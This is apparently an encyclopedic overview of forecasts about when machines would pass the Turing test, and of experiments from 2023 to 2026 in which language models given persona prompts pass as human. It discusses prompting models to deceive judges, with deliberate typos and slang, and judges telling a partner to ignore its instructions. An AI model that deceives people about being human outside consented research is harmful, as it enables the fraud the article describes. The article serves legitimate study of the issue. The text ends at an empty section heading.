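# Forecasts of when machines would pass as human in conversation, and how they fared

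## What a forecast about passing as human has to specify

The Turing test is a text-only conversation after which a judge must say whether a hidden partner is a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the imitation game. Ever since, people have predicted when a machine would pass it. Some gave a year, some gave a probability, and two staked money. Whether they were right depends on what they meant by passing, which varied.

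### The imitation game

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and then decides which is which. They communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't judge by tone of voice. The man tries to cause a wrong answer and the woman tries to help the interrogator, though the man can also type anything she types to vouch for herself. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

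The interrogator may raise any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the player declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and takes about half a minute to add 34957 to 70764, giving an answer of 105621, which is 100 too low. Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, lists a long pause and a plausible wrong answer among the machine's permitted moves. Copeland also introduced the usual term for the human participant with whom the machine is compared, the "foil".

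Most modern experiments drop the man and the woman from Turing's original game. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes a test in which the judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time. Both claim to be the human, and the judge picks the one they believe. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it. A judge who guesses at random will produce a win rate of 50% on average, however trusting or suspicious they are.

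Turing described another form of the test in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* A jury questions one hidden partner at a time, many times over, and the partner is sometimes a real man. Guessing works differently in this two-party test. If a judge cannot tell humans from machines and answers "human" with probability *q*, the machine passes with probability *q*, which might be 20% for a suspicious judge and 90% for a trusting one. If half of the partners are human, the judge's overall accuracy is ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*), or 50% for any *q*. If every partner is a machine, it is 1 − *q*.

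A machine's score in a two-party test means little without the rate at which the same judges took real people to be human. It also matters which games one counts. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that the more than 1.5 million players of an online game of two-minute chats guessed correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games against a program.

### The conditions that move the date

The same machine can pass one version of the test and fail another. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tested one small language model (a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue it) with American crowd workers as judges. Some judges chatted for two minutes with a single partner, not knowing it was always the program. Others had five minutes and two chat windows, one with the program and one with a person, and both humans earned a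 bonus if the judge got it right. The researchers ran each version with and without a persona prompt, which told the program to play a particular kind of human character. With the persona, judges were right 44% of the time in the short single chat and 71% in the longer paired one. Without it, they were right 68% and 93% of the time.

Each of those four figures comes from only 29 to 41 judges. The two designs also differ in length, comparison, pay and instructions, so we can't tell which of these caused the gap. Some of it may come from the *q* problem, because a judge who leans towards "human" scores badly when every partner is a program. But the rough size of the effect matters most for dating a pass, and changing the format moved accuracy by about 25 points with the same machine.

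**Length.** Five minutes comes from Turing's forecast, and experimenters have made it a convention. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, argue that he set no limit on the game itself. They let judges take as long as they liked, which came to 14 minutes on average, and 36 of 37 judges correctly identified the model GPT-4-Turbo. It is tempting to credit the extra time. Yet in their own data the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, and when Jones and Bergen tripled their limit to 15 minutes, the models with a persona prompt still passed. (Temtsin and colleagues had told their model to answer in formal language, which may have hurt it more than the clock did.)

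Minutes are an awkward unit for the length of a test because people read and type at different speeds. *X-TURING* (2024) favours counting turns for this reason. Jones and Bergen's five-minute games had a median length of eight messages. By contrast, the bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, due for settlement in 2029, calls for two-hour interviews.

A forecast has to specify who the judge will be. Turing said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines. A forecaster who imagines the judge as an AI researcher with a list of known weaknesses should expect a later date. Results also vary among laypeople. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, with a persona prompt, won 65% of its games when the judges were paid online workers and 45% when they were undergraduates, who could ask a fellow student about slang or places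 to eat on campus. Language might matter for similar reasons, but *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which hypothesized that Finnish would make imitation harder, reported 17 right verdicts, 16 wrong ones and three undecided.

**The pass mark.** Turing's forecast implied that judges would give the wrong verdict 30% of the time, and people often cite that figure as his standard. *Who are you?* rightly separates the forecast from his criterion, which was the comparison with the man and the woman. Copeland reads the original game as part of the scoring, so the machine does well if judges err about it as often as they err about the man. Temtsin and colleagues played that version and found judges right in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Turing's criterion and the 50% mark may therefore be nearly equivalent in practice.

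The 30% mark is far more lenient than the 50% mark. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, fell only three points short of it, with a 27% win rate with Jones and Bergen's online workers. In the online game where players were right about programs 60% of the time, the programs passed as human 40% of the time, which is enough for the 30% mark but not the 50% mark.

A small or careless experiment can meet the "no better than guessing" standard by accident. The 33 decided verdicts in the Finnish test are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about one-third to about two-thirds. Jones and Bergen guarded against careless judging by including ELIZA, which their judges told apart from humans at well above the guessing rate, and by testing the stronger claim that judges pick a model as the human more often than they pick the real person.

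OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its Turing test games with a persona prompt and 36% when told only to convince the judge that it was human. Turing would probably not have considered the persona cheating. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, quotes him as allowing the machine "all sorts of tricks". A forecast still has to specify whether the machine must pass when someone merely asks it to, or whether it counts if a determined person can get it to pass, which will happen earlier.

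A forecast has to specify whether the conversation is typed or spoken. Turing deliberately excluded voices from his test, so a forecast about telephone calls concerns a different test. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, human judges correctly classified 84% of the conversations between a person and a machine.

Turing himself gave two dates. In 1950 he expected that within about fifty years a machine could pass as human in five minutes of questioning by an average interrogator. On the radio in 1952 he said it would take "at least 100 years" for a machine to pass with no questions barred. He may have given a longer estimate because the test was harder, not because he had changed his mind.

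### Loss of detection

Loss of detection is the threshold that matters most outside the laboratory. It is the point at which judges of a given kind, in a test of a given length, can no longer tell machines from humans better than by guessing. Its date therefore depends on the judges and the length of the test. Students in a five-minute chat may reach that point years before specialists in a two-hour interview do.

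Until machines pass as human, people who meet one posing as a person have some chance of noticing, so their own suspicion can serve as a safeguard. Afterwards they cannot rely on noticing and need other protection, such as proof of identity or a duty on companies to disclose their machines. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones said that people who talk to strangers online should be much less confident that the strangers are human. Bergen said such machines might be exploited by people after social security numbers, votes or sales. Knowing the technology does not seem to help much, since neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted which judges did well.

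Machines probably pass as human in everyday life earlier than they do in experiments, so the date from an experiment is an imperfect guide. Judges in a three-party test know that one partner is a machine and have nothing to do but find it, while somebody on a dating site has no such warning. People could also regain some of their ability to spot machines if they can learn tactics for doing so. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges who typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore its instructions were right more often than others, although it is unclear whether the tactics worked or the better judges happened to use them.

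### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine when and how it is settled. These should include the length, judges, pass mark and other conditions above. Few early forecasters wrote any, so a reader has to work out from their statements what event they were predicting, then choose a scoring method that suits the form of the forecast.

The score for a forecast that names a single date is its error in years. If a forecaster named 2030 and the event came in 2024, the forecast was six years late. The exact date is rarely known, because machines are tested only when somebody organises a test. If the best machine failed under the stated conditions in 2021 and a newer one passed under the same conditions in 2024, the true date lies somewhere between, and the error is six to nine years. How far ahead the forecast looked also matters, since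 a six-year error is a much better result over fifty years than over seven. A forecast of "at least 100 years" gives only a minimum, so an earlier pass would prove it wrong but no result could show that it was close.

For a probability the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

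Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 85% chance of a machine passing by some deadline scores (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 if one passes and (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225, about 32 times as high, if none does. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 either way, which is a useful baseline.

Squaring the error gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 85% and says so has an expected score of 0.85 × 0.0225 + 0.15 × 0.7225 = 0.1275. Rounding up to certainty would give an expected 0.15, which is worse. But one outcome can't establish that 85% was the right number. Checking whether events a forecaster puts at 85% happen about 85% of the time takes many forecasts, and passing as human supplies only a handful of related events.

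Surveys and forecasting sites often report a range and a median date, which is the date the forecaster or group thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after. The median can be scored by how many years it was off, and the range by whether the event fell inside it. An 80% range should miss one time in five, so a single miss proves little, as does a hit if the range spanned sixty years.

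All of this assumes that somebody holds the test. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal for fooling half of the judges in a three-party game. According to Temtsin and colleagues, no program ever earned it. Anyone who had predicted a silver medal by 2025 was wrong, but the contest had ended, so the result is not evidence of what machines could do in 2025. A forecast that a machine will win a contest comes true only if a machine becomes good enough and people organise the contest. A forecaster who gives the first a 95% chance, and the second a 60% chance if the first happens, should say 57%.

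If nobody holds the test, the person who settles the question can count it as a "no", declare it void, or accept the nearest experiment that was run. A forecaster who gave a pass an 85% chance would get a Brier score of 0.7225 under the first ruling and no score under the second. Under the third, the score would be 0.0225 if the substitute experiment ended in a pass.

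## What controlled experiments found from 2023 on

Few Turing tests before 2023 were controlled experiments, in which researchers assign judges to people and machines at random and include a weak program to check whether the judges are paying attention. They began running such experiments in 2023, once large language models looked capable of passing. At first, judges were right more often than not. By 2025, they judged one machine, rather than the real person, to be the human in almost three-quarters of rounds. But in another experiment published that year, a machine fooled only one judge in 37.

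### Two-party tests

Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) described the largest and least tightly controlled test in *Human or Not?*, which covered the first month of an online game of two-minute chats built by their company, AI21 Labs. Players had 20 seconds and at most 100 characters for each message, so a typical chat had four or five messages from each side. The programs ran on several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, and AI21 gave them names, home towns, jobs, temperaments and information about the local weather. They typed with a delay, made spelling mistakes, and sometimes left the chat after a player sent offensive messages.

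Players recognised 73% of the people they met and 60% of the programs. Both figures are hard to interpret. AI21 included no weak program for comparison, so we can't tell players who were fooled from players who weren't trying. Many players also pretended to be programs for fun, which presumably made people harder to recognise.

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) gave judges five minutes, compared with two in AI21's experiment, and allowed messages three times as long. They recruited volunteers through social media and analysed 4,730 games. They had excluded about 2,100 others in which the judge had met only programs in the previous three games and might have come to expect another. With its best prompt, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of 855 games. People passed in 66% of theirs, ELIZA in 22%, and the older GPT-3.5 in 20% at best. With one of AI21's prompts, GPT-4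 passed in 21% of 43 games, about half the rate of AI21's own programs in their shorter chats.

A public website attracts repeat players who may know a lot about chatbots. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) instead paid 500 online participants to play a single five-minute game each. About 100 of them were the humans being judged, and the researchers randomly assigned the rest to judge GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person. Judges took GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. Jones and Bergen had decided in advance that GPT-4 would pass if its rate was statistically indistinguishable from 50% and ELIZA's was clearly lower, and by that definition it passed.

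The title of that paper overstates the result, because judges did take real people to be human more often than GPT-4, and the difference was statistically significant. Suppose that judges take people to be human at rate *h* and a machine at rate *m*, and that half of their partners are machines. Then

accuracy = ½*h* + ½(1 − *m*) = ½ + ½(*h* − *m*)

By this calculation, judges' accuracy was 56.5% for GPT-4, compared with 58% for the best prompt in the 2023 test and 66.5% for AI21's game. So judges were getting worse at detecting machines but still did a little better than guessing.

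In the published version of their paper, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with undergraduates and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o, using the same prompt. Judges took GPT-4o to be human in 77% of games and real people to be human in 71%, an accuracy of 47%. The researchers also softened their claim about a first pass, saying it now held "on some interpretations".

### The three-party test

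Jones and Bergen released their three-party study as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published it in May 2026. They expected this format to be harder for the machine, since the judge can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom a judge compared with a machine. Judges had five minutes to chat with the human and the machine on a split screen. Over four rounds, each judge met GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, Llama-3.1-405B with the same prompt, one of those two models without it, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o. The persona was a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose the persona and the two models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven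 models.

The models without a persona still received a prompt with instructions to convince the judge that they were human, an explanation of the game, and recent news. The results come from 1,023 games.

| Program | Win rate, students | Win rate, online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
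| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A win rate near 50% could mean that the machine imitates people very well or that the judges chose at random. Results for ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, help distinguish between these explanations. Judges choosing at random would pick ELIZA as the human about half the time, but both groups picked it far less often, so they could spot a poor imitation under the same conditions. This shows that they made enough effort to detect ELIZA, but not that they tried hard.

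Careless judging is less likely to explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, because it pulls win rates towards 50%, and GPT-4.5's was significantly above 50% in both groups. The judges could tell GPT-4.5 from a person to some extent, but they took the differences as signs that it was the human. Someone who had read the results could have identified the human more often than not by choosing whichever partner seemed less human. Llama's 56% is closer to the 50% expected when judges can't tell a model from a person.

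Reports of the study usually say that the models passed only with the persona, which is true for the students but uncertain for the online workers. With the workers, the win rates without a persona (47% for Llama and 42% for GPT-4.5) were not significantly below 50%. But each figure rests on only about 70 games, and GPT-4.5's was not significantly better than ELIZA's either, so the data don't establish whether the workers could detect a model without a persona.

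### Fifteen minutes

Many people complained that five minutes is too short, so Jones and Bergen ran a further experiment in which 205 paid online workers played 396 fifteen-minute games that they could not end early. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%, according to Dolan's article for the news site PsyPost, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026).

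Among online workers, Llama's rate fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the fifteen-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Llama's overall rate in the five-minute games was also 56%, but that figure includes students, who were better judges and did not take part in the fifteen-minute experiment. Differences of this size could be chance in samples this small, but they fit a pattern in the original games, where judges did better against Llama the longer the conversation lasted. Extra time probably helps judges somewhat, but fifteen minutes was still not enough for them to beat these models.

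GPT-5's 59% is lower than GPT-4.5's 76% with the same kind of judges, but both the model and the conversation length changed, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at imitating people.

### The tests that machines failed

Temtsin and colleagues found that judges almost always identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine, and argued that the tests behind earlier claims of a pass had not followed Turing's instructions faithfully. Restrepo Echavarría (2025) also reported a test that the machine failed, and Jones and Bergen put the detection rate for older models in three-party tests at over 90%.

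The age of the models alone is unlikely to explain these failures. GPT-4-Turbo won one game in 37, or 3%, and even allowing for the small sample, its true win rate is unlikely to exceed about 14%. ELIZA won 17% of the time in fifteen-minute games. GPT-4-Turbo is a far better conversationalist than ELIZA, so something about the set-up must have given it away, more likely the instruction to write formally than the length of the games. Most people don't chat in formal prose, so a judge who sees one partner doing so has a strong clue from the first reply.

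### Prompt, model and time

The clearest evidence of what affects win rates comes from comparisons within one experiment, where judges encountered the different versions at random. In the three-party study, adding a persona to the prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points and Llama's by 18. Replacing GPT-4.5 with Llama while keeping the persona lowered the win rate by 17 points, and moving from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, both without a persona, raised it by 15. Tripling the length of the game lowered it by perhaps ten points, but that estimate compares separate experiments. The prompt therefore had the largest effect among recent models, although no one has tested games nearly as long as some forecasters had in mind.

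Other experiments also found that results depend on the prompt. The persona lowered judges' accuracy by more than 20 points in both formats that Rahimov and colleagues tried. In the 2023 public test, GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on its instructions. The 6% comes from only 18 games, but another prompt, tried 446 times, reached just 31%. *Who are you?* correctly calls the effect strongly prompt-dependent.

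The persona works largely because judges look for typos, slang and a casual tone as signs of a person, and a prompt can supply all of these. When Jones and Bergen changed only how many mistakes they told GPT-4 to make, the version with more mistakes usually did better, by 15 points in one case. (Small comparisons like this need caution, because the same prompt's results differed by 20 points when they changed only the randomness of the model's wording.) In AI21's game, players who commented on spelling identified programs 55% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Jannai and colleagues suspected that these players had noticed a deliberate error and assumed a human had made it.

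Even with a good prompt, a program needs a good model to pass as human. In 2023, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 50% of games when it used one prompt, but took GPT-3.5 for a human in only 14% with the same prompt. The following year GPT-3.5 reached 50% with a revised version of that prompt. The jump is surprising, but the 14% comes from just 28 games, and OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime. ELIZA is a better example of a persona that isn't enough by itself. It plays a psychotherapist who turns the user's statements into questions, and about three-quarters of judges recognize it as a machine.

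### Newer models, Finnish and speech

In May 2026 two Finnish researchers tested ChatGPT 5.2 without writing a persona for it. They gave the model the same description of the experiment that the human participants received, asked it to write a prompt that would help a language model pass as human, and then used that prompt. It produced the nearly even split of verdicts in *Cultural Competence in Context*.

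In UC San Diego's account of the three-party study, Bergen said that the earlier models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could work it out, at least well enough for these judges. The researchers did add one instruction, to make each answer about as long as the human's, which removed a clue that judges might otherwise have used.

The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes but involved less conversation than Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games. Each participant was judging and answering at the same time, and the median judge asked only five questions.

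The judges also explained their choice after every question, so the researchers could compare strategies. They scored each strategy as correct verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by all verdicts, so guessing would average 0. Judges who went by language, most often by colloquial Finnish, scored −0.35, much worse than guessing. Those who looked for a personal self, with memories and tastes, scored 0.14, and those who probed for known limits of language models scored 0.29. The last figure comes from only 24 questions and just missed statistical significance. Still, the scores suggest that these judges might have done better if they had ignored how their partners wrote.

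In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested over 3,800 people with texts by GPT-4 and GPT-5, without live conversation. Participants read a short story about, for example, deception or irony, then two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a model. When they had to pick the human answer, their sensitivity (where 0 means guessing) was 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5, so they could still tell the sources apart, though only barely with GPT-5.

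Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to separate the answers by features such as length, punctuation and typos. It was right 98% of the time for GPT-4 and about 93% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also did much better than people as a judge. The machine's text therefore still differed measurably from human text, but people were failing to use the difference. If the same holds in live conversation, judges might regain some of their ability through training or software. People who reported using chatbots more often were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, and judges in the 2023 public test improved as they played more games.

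Machines remain easier to detect in speech than in text, although the judges in *Human or Machine?* also could not interact with the speakers. They listened to five dialogues per round, in Chinese or English, and decided whether the second speaker was a machine. They might have done even better if they could have interrupted and asked questions.

### Whether the results count as a pass

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the models succeeded by trickery. He compares their persona, a young introvert who uses slang, to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy in a 2014 contest and hid its limits by changing the subject. He points out that ChatGPT without a persona lost to ELIZA. He considers fooling untrained people for five minutes a low bar, and little evidence of whether a system could fool a trained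 judge for hours. He thinks the test measures human gullibility rather than intelligence.

The comparison with ELIZA is weaker than it sounds because the model that scored below ELIZA was GPT-4o, an older one that Jones and Bergen had included as a baseline, and the two-point gap was well within chance. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 36% of its games, compared with 23% for ELIZA, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

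Giving a model a persona fits Turing's game, which requires imitation and allows the machine to use tricks. A human contestant already has an age, a home town and a way of typing, but a language model needs a prompt to supply them. The prompt gives only a short sketch, from which the model must improvise answers to whatever the judge asks. A persona alone is not enough, or ELIZA would have done better. The Finnish result also weakens the claim that a human has to coach the machine. Who wrote the persona matters little for the risk of fraud, because a fraudster can write one too, and Jones describes prompting the models to this standard as "relatively easy".

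Marcus's criticism of the judges is better supported. None of the experiments with live conversation was an adversarial test, in which judges know what machines are bad at and set out to expose them. There are hints that such judges would do better. In the 2024 two-party test, judges who asked about logic or maths were right in 78% of games. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *large language models pass the turing test* tried Jones and Bergen's website and asked both partners how many words were in the question. The machine said eight, and repeated it when challenged. The human correctly said nine and seemed puzzled to be asked again. This was only one game against an unknown model, and such a question stops working once models can count words correctly. The Finnish researchers mention another kind of expertise. In a 2025 test among rock climbers, a model used the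 slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

The forum participant did not want to use the word "pass" until a machine succeeded under much stricter conditions. Another replied that Turing had written of an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. The first conceded the point about Turing's wording but maintained that the stricter test was the more useful measure of general ability.

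Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks the argument can't be settled as usually put, because there is no single Turing test to pass. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's contrast between friendly conversation with an ordinary judge who has no particular interest in catching a machine, and aggressive probing by an expert. Jones and Bergen's judges fall somewhere between the two, since they were ordinary people trying to catch a machine.

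Marcus's point about intelligence can be correct without affecting the forecasts, because most of them concern what a judge will conclude rather than what happens inside the machine. Ordinary judges could no longer detect the machine in five-minute typed chats by March 2025, when Jones and Bergen released the three-party results. This may have happened earlier, since nobody had previously run a large three-party test with a good persona prompt, and the GPT-4 that came within a few points of defeating judges in the two-party test was a version from June 2023. The evidence for fifteen-minute chats dates from the version of the study published in May 2026. These experiments don't provide a date for trained judges or for the two-hour interviews in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet.

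The table covers the live typed tests. In the two-party rows, the result is the share of games in which judges thought the machine was human, with the figure for real people in brackets. In the three-party rows, the result is the machine's win rate, except for the Finnish test.

| Study | Format | Length | Judges | Best result for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, 2023 | Two-party | 2 minutes | Over 1.5 million players | Various models: 40% (73%) |
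| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | Two-party | Up to 5 minutes | Online volunteers, 4,730 games | GPT-4: 49.7% (66%) |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | Two-party | 5 minutes | About 400 paid online workers | GPT-4: 54% (67%) |
| Jones and colleagues, 2025 | Two-party | 5 minutes | Undergraduates | GPT-4o: 77% (71%) |
| Temtsin and colleagues, 2025 | Three-party | No limit, 14 minutes on average | 37 | GPT-4-Turbo: 3% |
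| Rahimov and colleagues, 2025 | Three-party | 5 minutes | 29 to 41 crowd workers per version | Small language model: 29% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | Three-party | 5 minutes | 126 students, 158 paid online workers | GPT-4.5: 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026, longer games | Three-party | 15 minutes | 205 paid online workers | GPT-5: 59% |
| *Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026 | Three-party, in Finnish | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 36 | ChatGPT 5.2: 16 judges wrong, 17 right, 3 undecided |

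## Turing's forecasts of 1950 and 1952

Turing made three predictions of when machines would succeed at his imitation game, in print in 1950 and on BBC radio in 1951 and 1952. The 1950 forecast is the best known and most precise, and the only one that gives an error rate.

### The wording of the 1950 forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. Copeland, in a commentary on Turing's predictions, points out that some scholars have misreported this as a claim that machines would deceive the interrogator 70% of the time.

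Turing was predicting what programmers would be able to do, not what they would do, so a lack of successful programs in 2000 doesn't strictly prove him wrong. But he accepted that a test should settle the matter, and wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment. He imagined using several interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. "Average interrogator" could mean a typical person or an average over many people, but the two are nearly equivalent in an experiment with a broad sample of judges.

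The storage figure could be a condition or an estimate. If Turing meant that a machine of that size had to succeed, almost certainly none of the language models that have beaten judges counts, because they are far larger. But he said later in the paper that he would be surprised if the game required more than 10⁹ bits, which sounds like an estimate. If so, he could be wrong about the size and still right about the date.

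### Whether 30% was a pass mark

The 30% pass mark that some people cite comes from subtracting Turing's 70% from 100%. Turing gave the 70% figure as part of a statement of his own beliefs, several pages after setting his actual criterion, which compares the machine with a man pretending to be a woman. In 1952 he told radio listeners only that the machine had to fool "a considerable proportion" of the jury.

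Turing's forecast can be read as setting a pass mark of 30%. The 70% in it is the only number he attached to success in the game, and he proposed an experiment to check it. He also never said how often he expected the man to fool the interrogator. If he expected about 30% of the time, a machine that fulfilled the forecast would also meet his criterion of doing as well as the man. Nothing in the paper supports or rules out that he expected this, but it would have been a poor estimate. When Temtsin and colleagues ran the game with men and women, judges were wrong 57% of the time, so a machine that wins 30% of its games is a much worse impostor than the man.

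The 30% figure is therefore the right one for judging whether Turing's forecast came true, but reaching it doesn't mean a machine has passed his test. If he expected men to do about as well as they did in that experiment, he thought the best machines of 2000 would do well but still fall short.

### Memory, labour and the child machine

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, but he did estimate how much memory a machine would need to play the imitation game, and he had some ideas about how to fill it.

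Turing estimated how much storage a machine would need from the capacity of the brain. Estimates of that capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he favoured the low end. He thought that people use only a small part of it for the higher kinds of thinking and most of it for visual memories, so 10⁹ bits should be enough to play the game, at any rate against a blind man. He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. By his count the Manchester computer held 174,380 bits, so the game would need nearly 6,000 times as much storage, although he thought that 10⁷ bits was already practicable.

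Engineers delivered the hardware on time. A store of 10⁹ bits is 125 megabytes, about the working memory of an ordinary personal computer in 2000. The estimate of how much the game needs looks much worse, at least going by the machines that have succeeded so far. Llama-3.1-405B, one of those machines, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. At 16 bits each, they take up

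405 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² bits

or about 6,500 times Turing's figure. Engineers can squeeze each parameter into 4 bits, but the model would still be about 1,600 times too large. The full 6.5 × 10¹² bits is well inside the range of brain estimates that Turing quoted. He would have come closer if he hadn't chosen the low end and then cut it tenfold.

This calculation gives only an upper bound on the memory needed. Meta did not try to make Llama as small as it could be and still pass as human, and the model can answer questions about law and chemistry that nobody is likely to ask in a five-minute chat. The small language model that Rahimov and colleagues tested only just missed Turing's figure in the paired format, with judges right 71% of the time. A program that needs to fool judges only 30% of the time can probably be much smaller than Llama.

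Turing's forecast was less accurate on speed. He noted that electronic parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and concluded that computers probably didn't need to get any faster. Llama does about 8 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, roughly two per parameter, for every word or part of a word it produces. At a thousand operations a second, roughly the speed of computers in 1950, it would need more than 25 years to produce one word.

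For the programming, Turing did a sum. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people who worked steadily for fifty years might finish the job, if nothing went into the waste-paper basket:

1,000 × 60 × 50 × 365 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹

The arithmetic is fine, but the date doesn't come out of it. With 120 people the job would take twenty-five years, and Turing gave no reason to expect sixty. The fifty years look like a guess that he then checked for plausibility. (At his pace, it would take about 355,000 people fifty years to write out Llama's parameters by hand.)

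Turing wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped this would make it easy to program. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to make some behaviour more likely and some less. But these carry very little information, so the teacher would also need to give the machine orders in some kind of language.

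This part of Turing's reasoning held up best. Engineers wrote a comparatively short program to set Llama's parameters, rather than writing them by hand. The program started with random values and adjusted them as it learned to predict text. The engineers then used people's preferences between answers to shape how Llama replies. Turing also expected that the teacher would be largely ignorant of what happened inside the machine, and that a machine that learned would make mistakes without being coached to. Both are true of language models. But he wrongly assumed that the machine would need about as much teaching as a human child. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

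The tone of Turing's paper is another reason not to rely too heavily on the exact date. Copeland's introduction to the paper quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who regarded the paper more as propaganda than as a penetrating contribution to philosophy, and remembered Turing reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, likewise objects that people have turned a playful idea into a serious benchmark.

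### How late the machines were

The evidence from 2000 goes against Turing's 1950 forecast. According to Copeland's commentary on Turing, judges at a Dartmouth College contest that January mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. How late the machines were depends on which result one accepts as the first success.

| Candidate outcome | Judges who took the machine for human | Error in the date |
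|---|---|---|
| Contest of 2014 | Over 30% by the organisers' count, disputed | 14 years late |
| Two-party tests of 2023 | 40% in AI21's two-minute game, 49.7% in Jones and Bergen's five-minute test | 23 years late |
| Two-party test of 2024 | 54% | 24 years late |
| Three-party test of 2025 | 73% | 25 years late |

Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum, says that the 2014 winner, Eugene Goostman, did not pass the Turing test. She is right if passing means doing as well as the man in Turing's game, but a program could do much worse than that and still fulfil Turing's forecast. Whether Eugene Goostman fulfilled it depends on how the organisers ran the contest and whom they chose as judges.

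The two-party tests don't quite match Turing's wording, because he described a game in which the interrogator compares two players. But judges' overall accuracy, which also counts their mistakes about real people, was well below 70% with GPT-4 in both 2023 and 2024, so GPT-4 did well enough by either measure.

However, counting the times judges mistake a human for a program can give silly results. Copeland also describes a test of Parry, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, in which judges were wrong in five of ten interviews. In four of those five, the judge mistook a human for the program. Counting all five gives an accuracy of 50% in a study published in 1980, which would make Turing's forecast twenty years too pessimistic.

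The three-party test of 2025 is the closest to the game Turing described, and its result is fairly clear. With a persona, GPT-4.5 won more than twice as many games as his forecast required. Even without one, GPT-4.5 and Llama each won more than 30% of their games overall, although not with the students.

Excluding the disputed contest, the machines were 23 to 25 years late and took about half as long again as Turing had expected. They may have been good enough slightly earlier, because GPT-3.5, which reached 50% in the 2024 test, first came out in 2022. However, OpenAI updated it between its release and the test.

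### How easy it is to reach 30%

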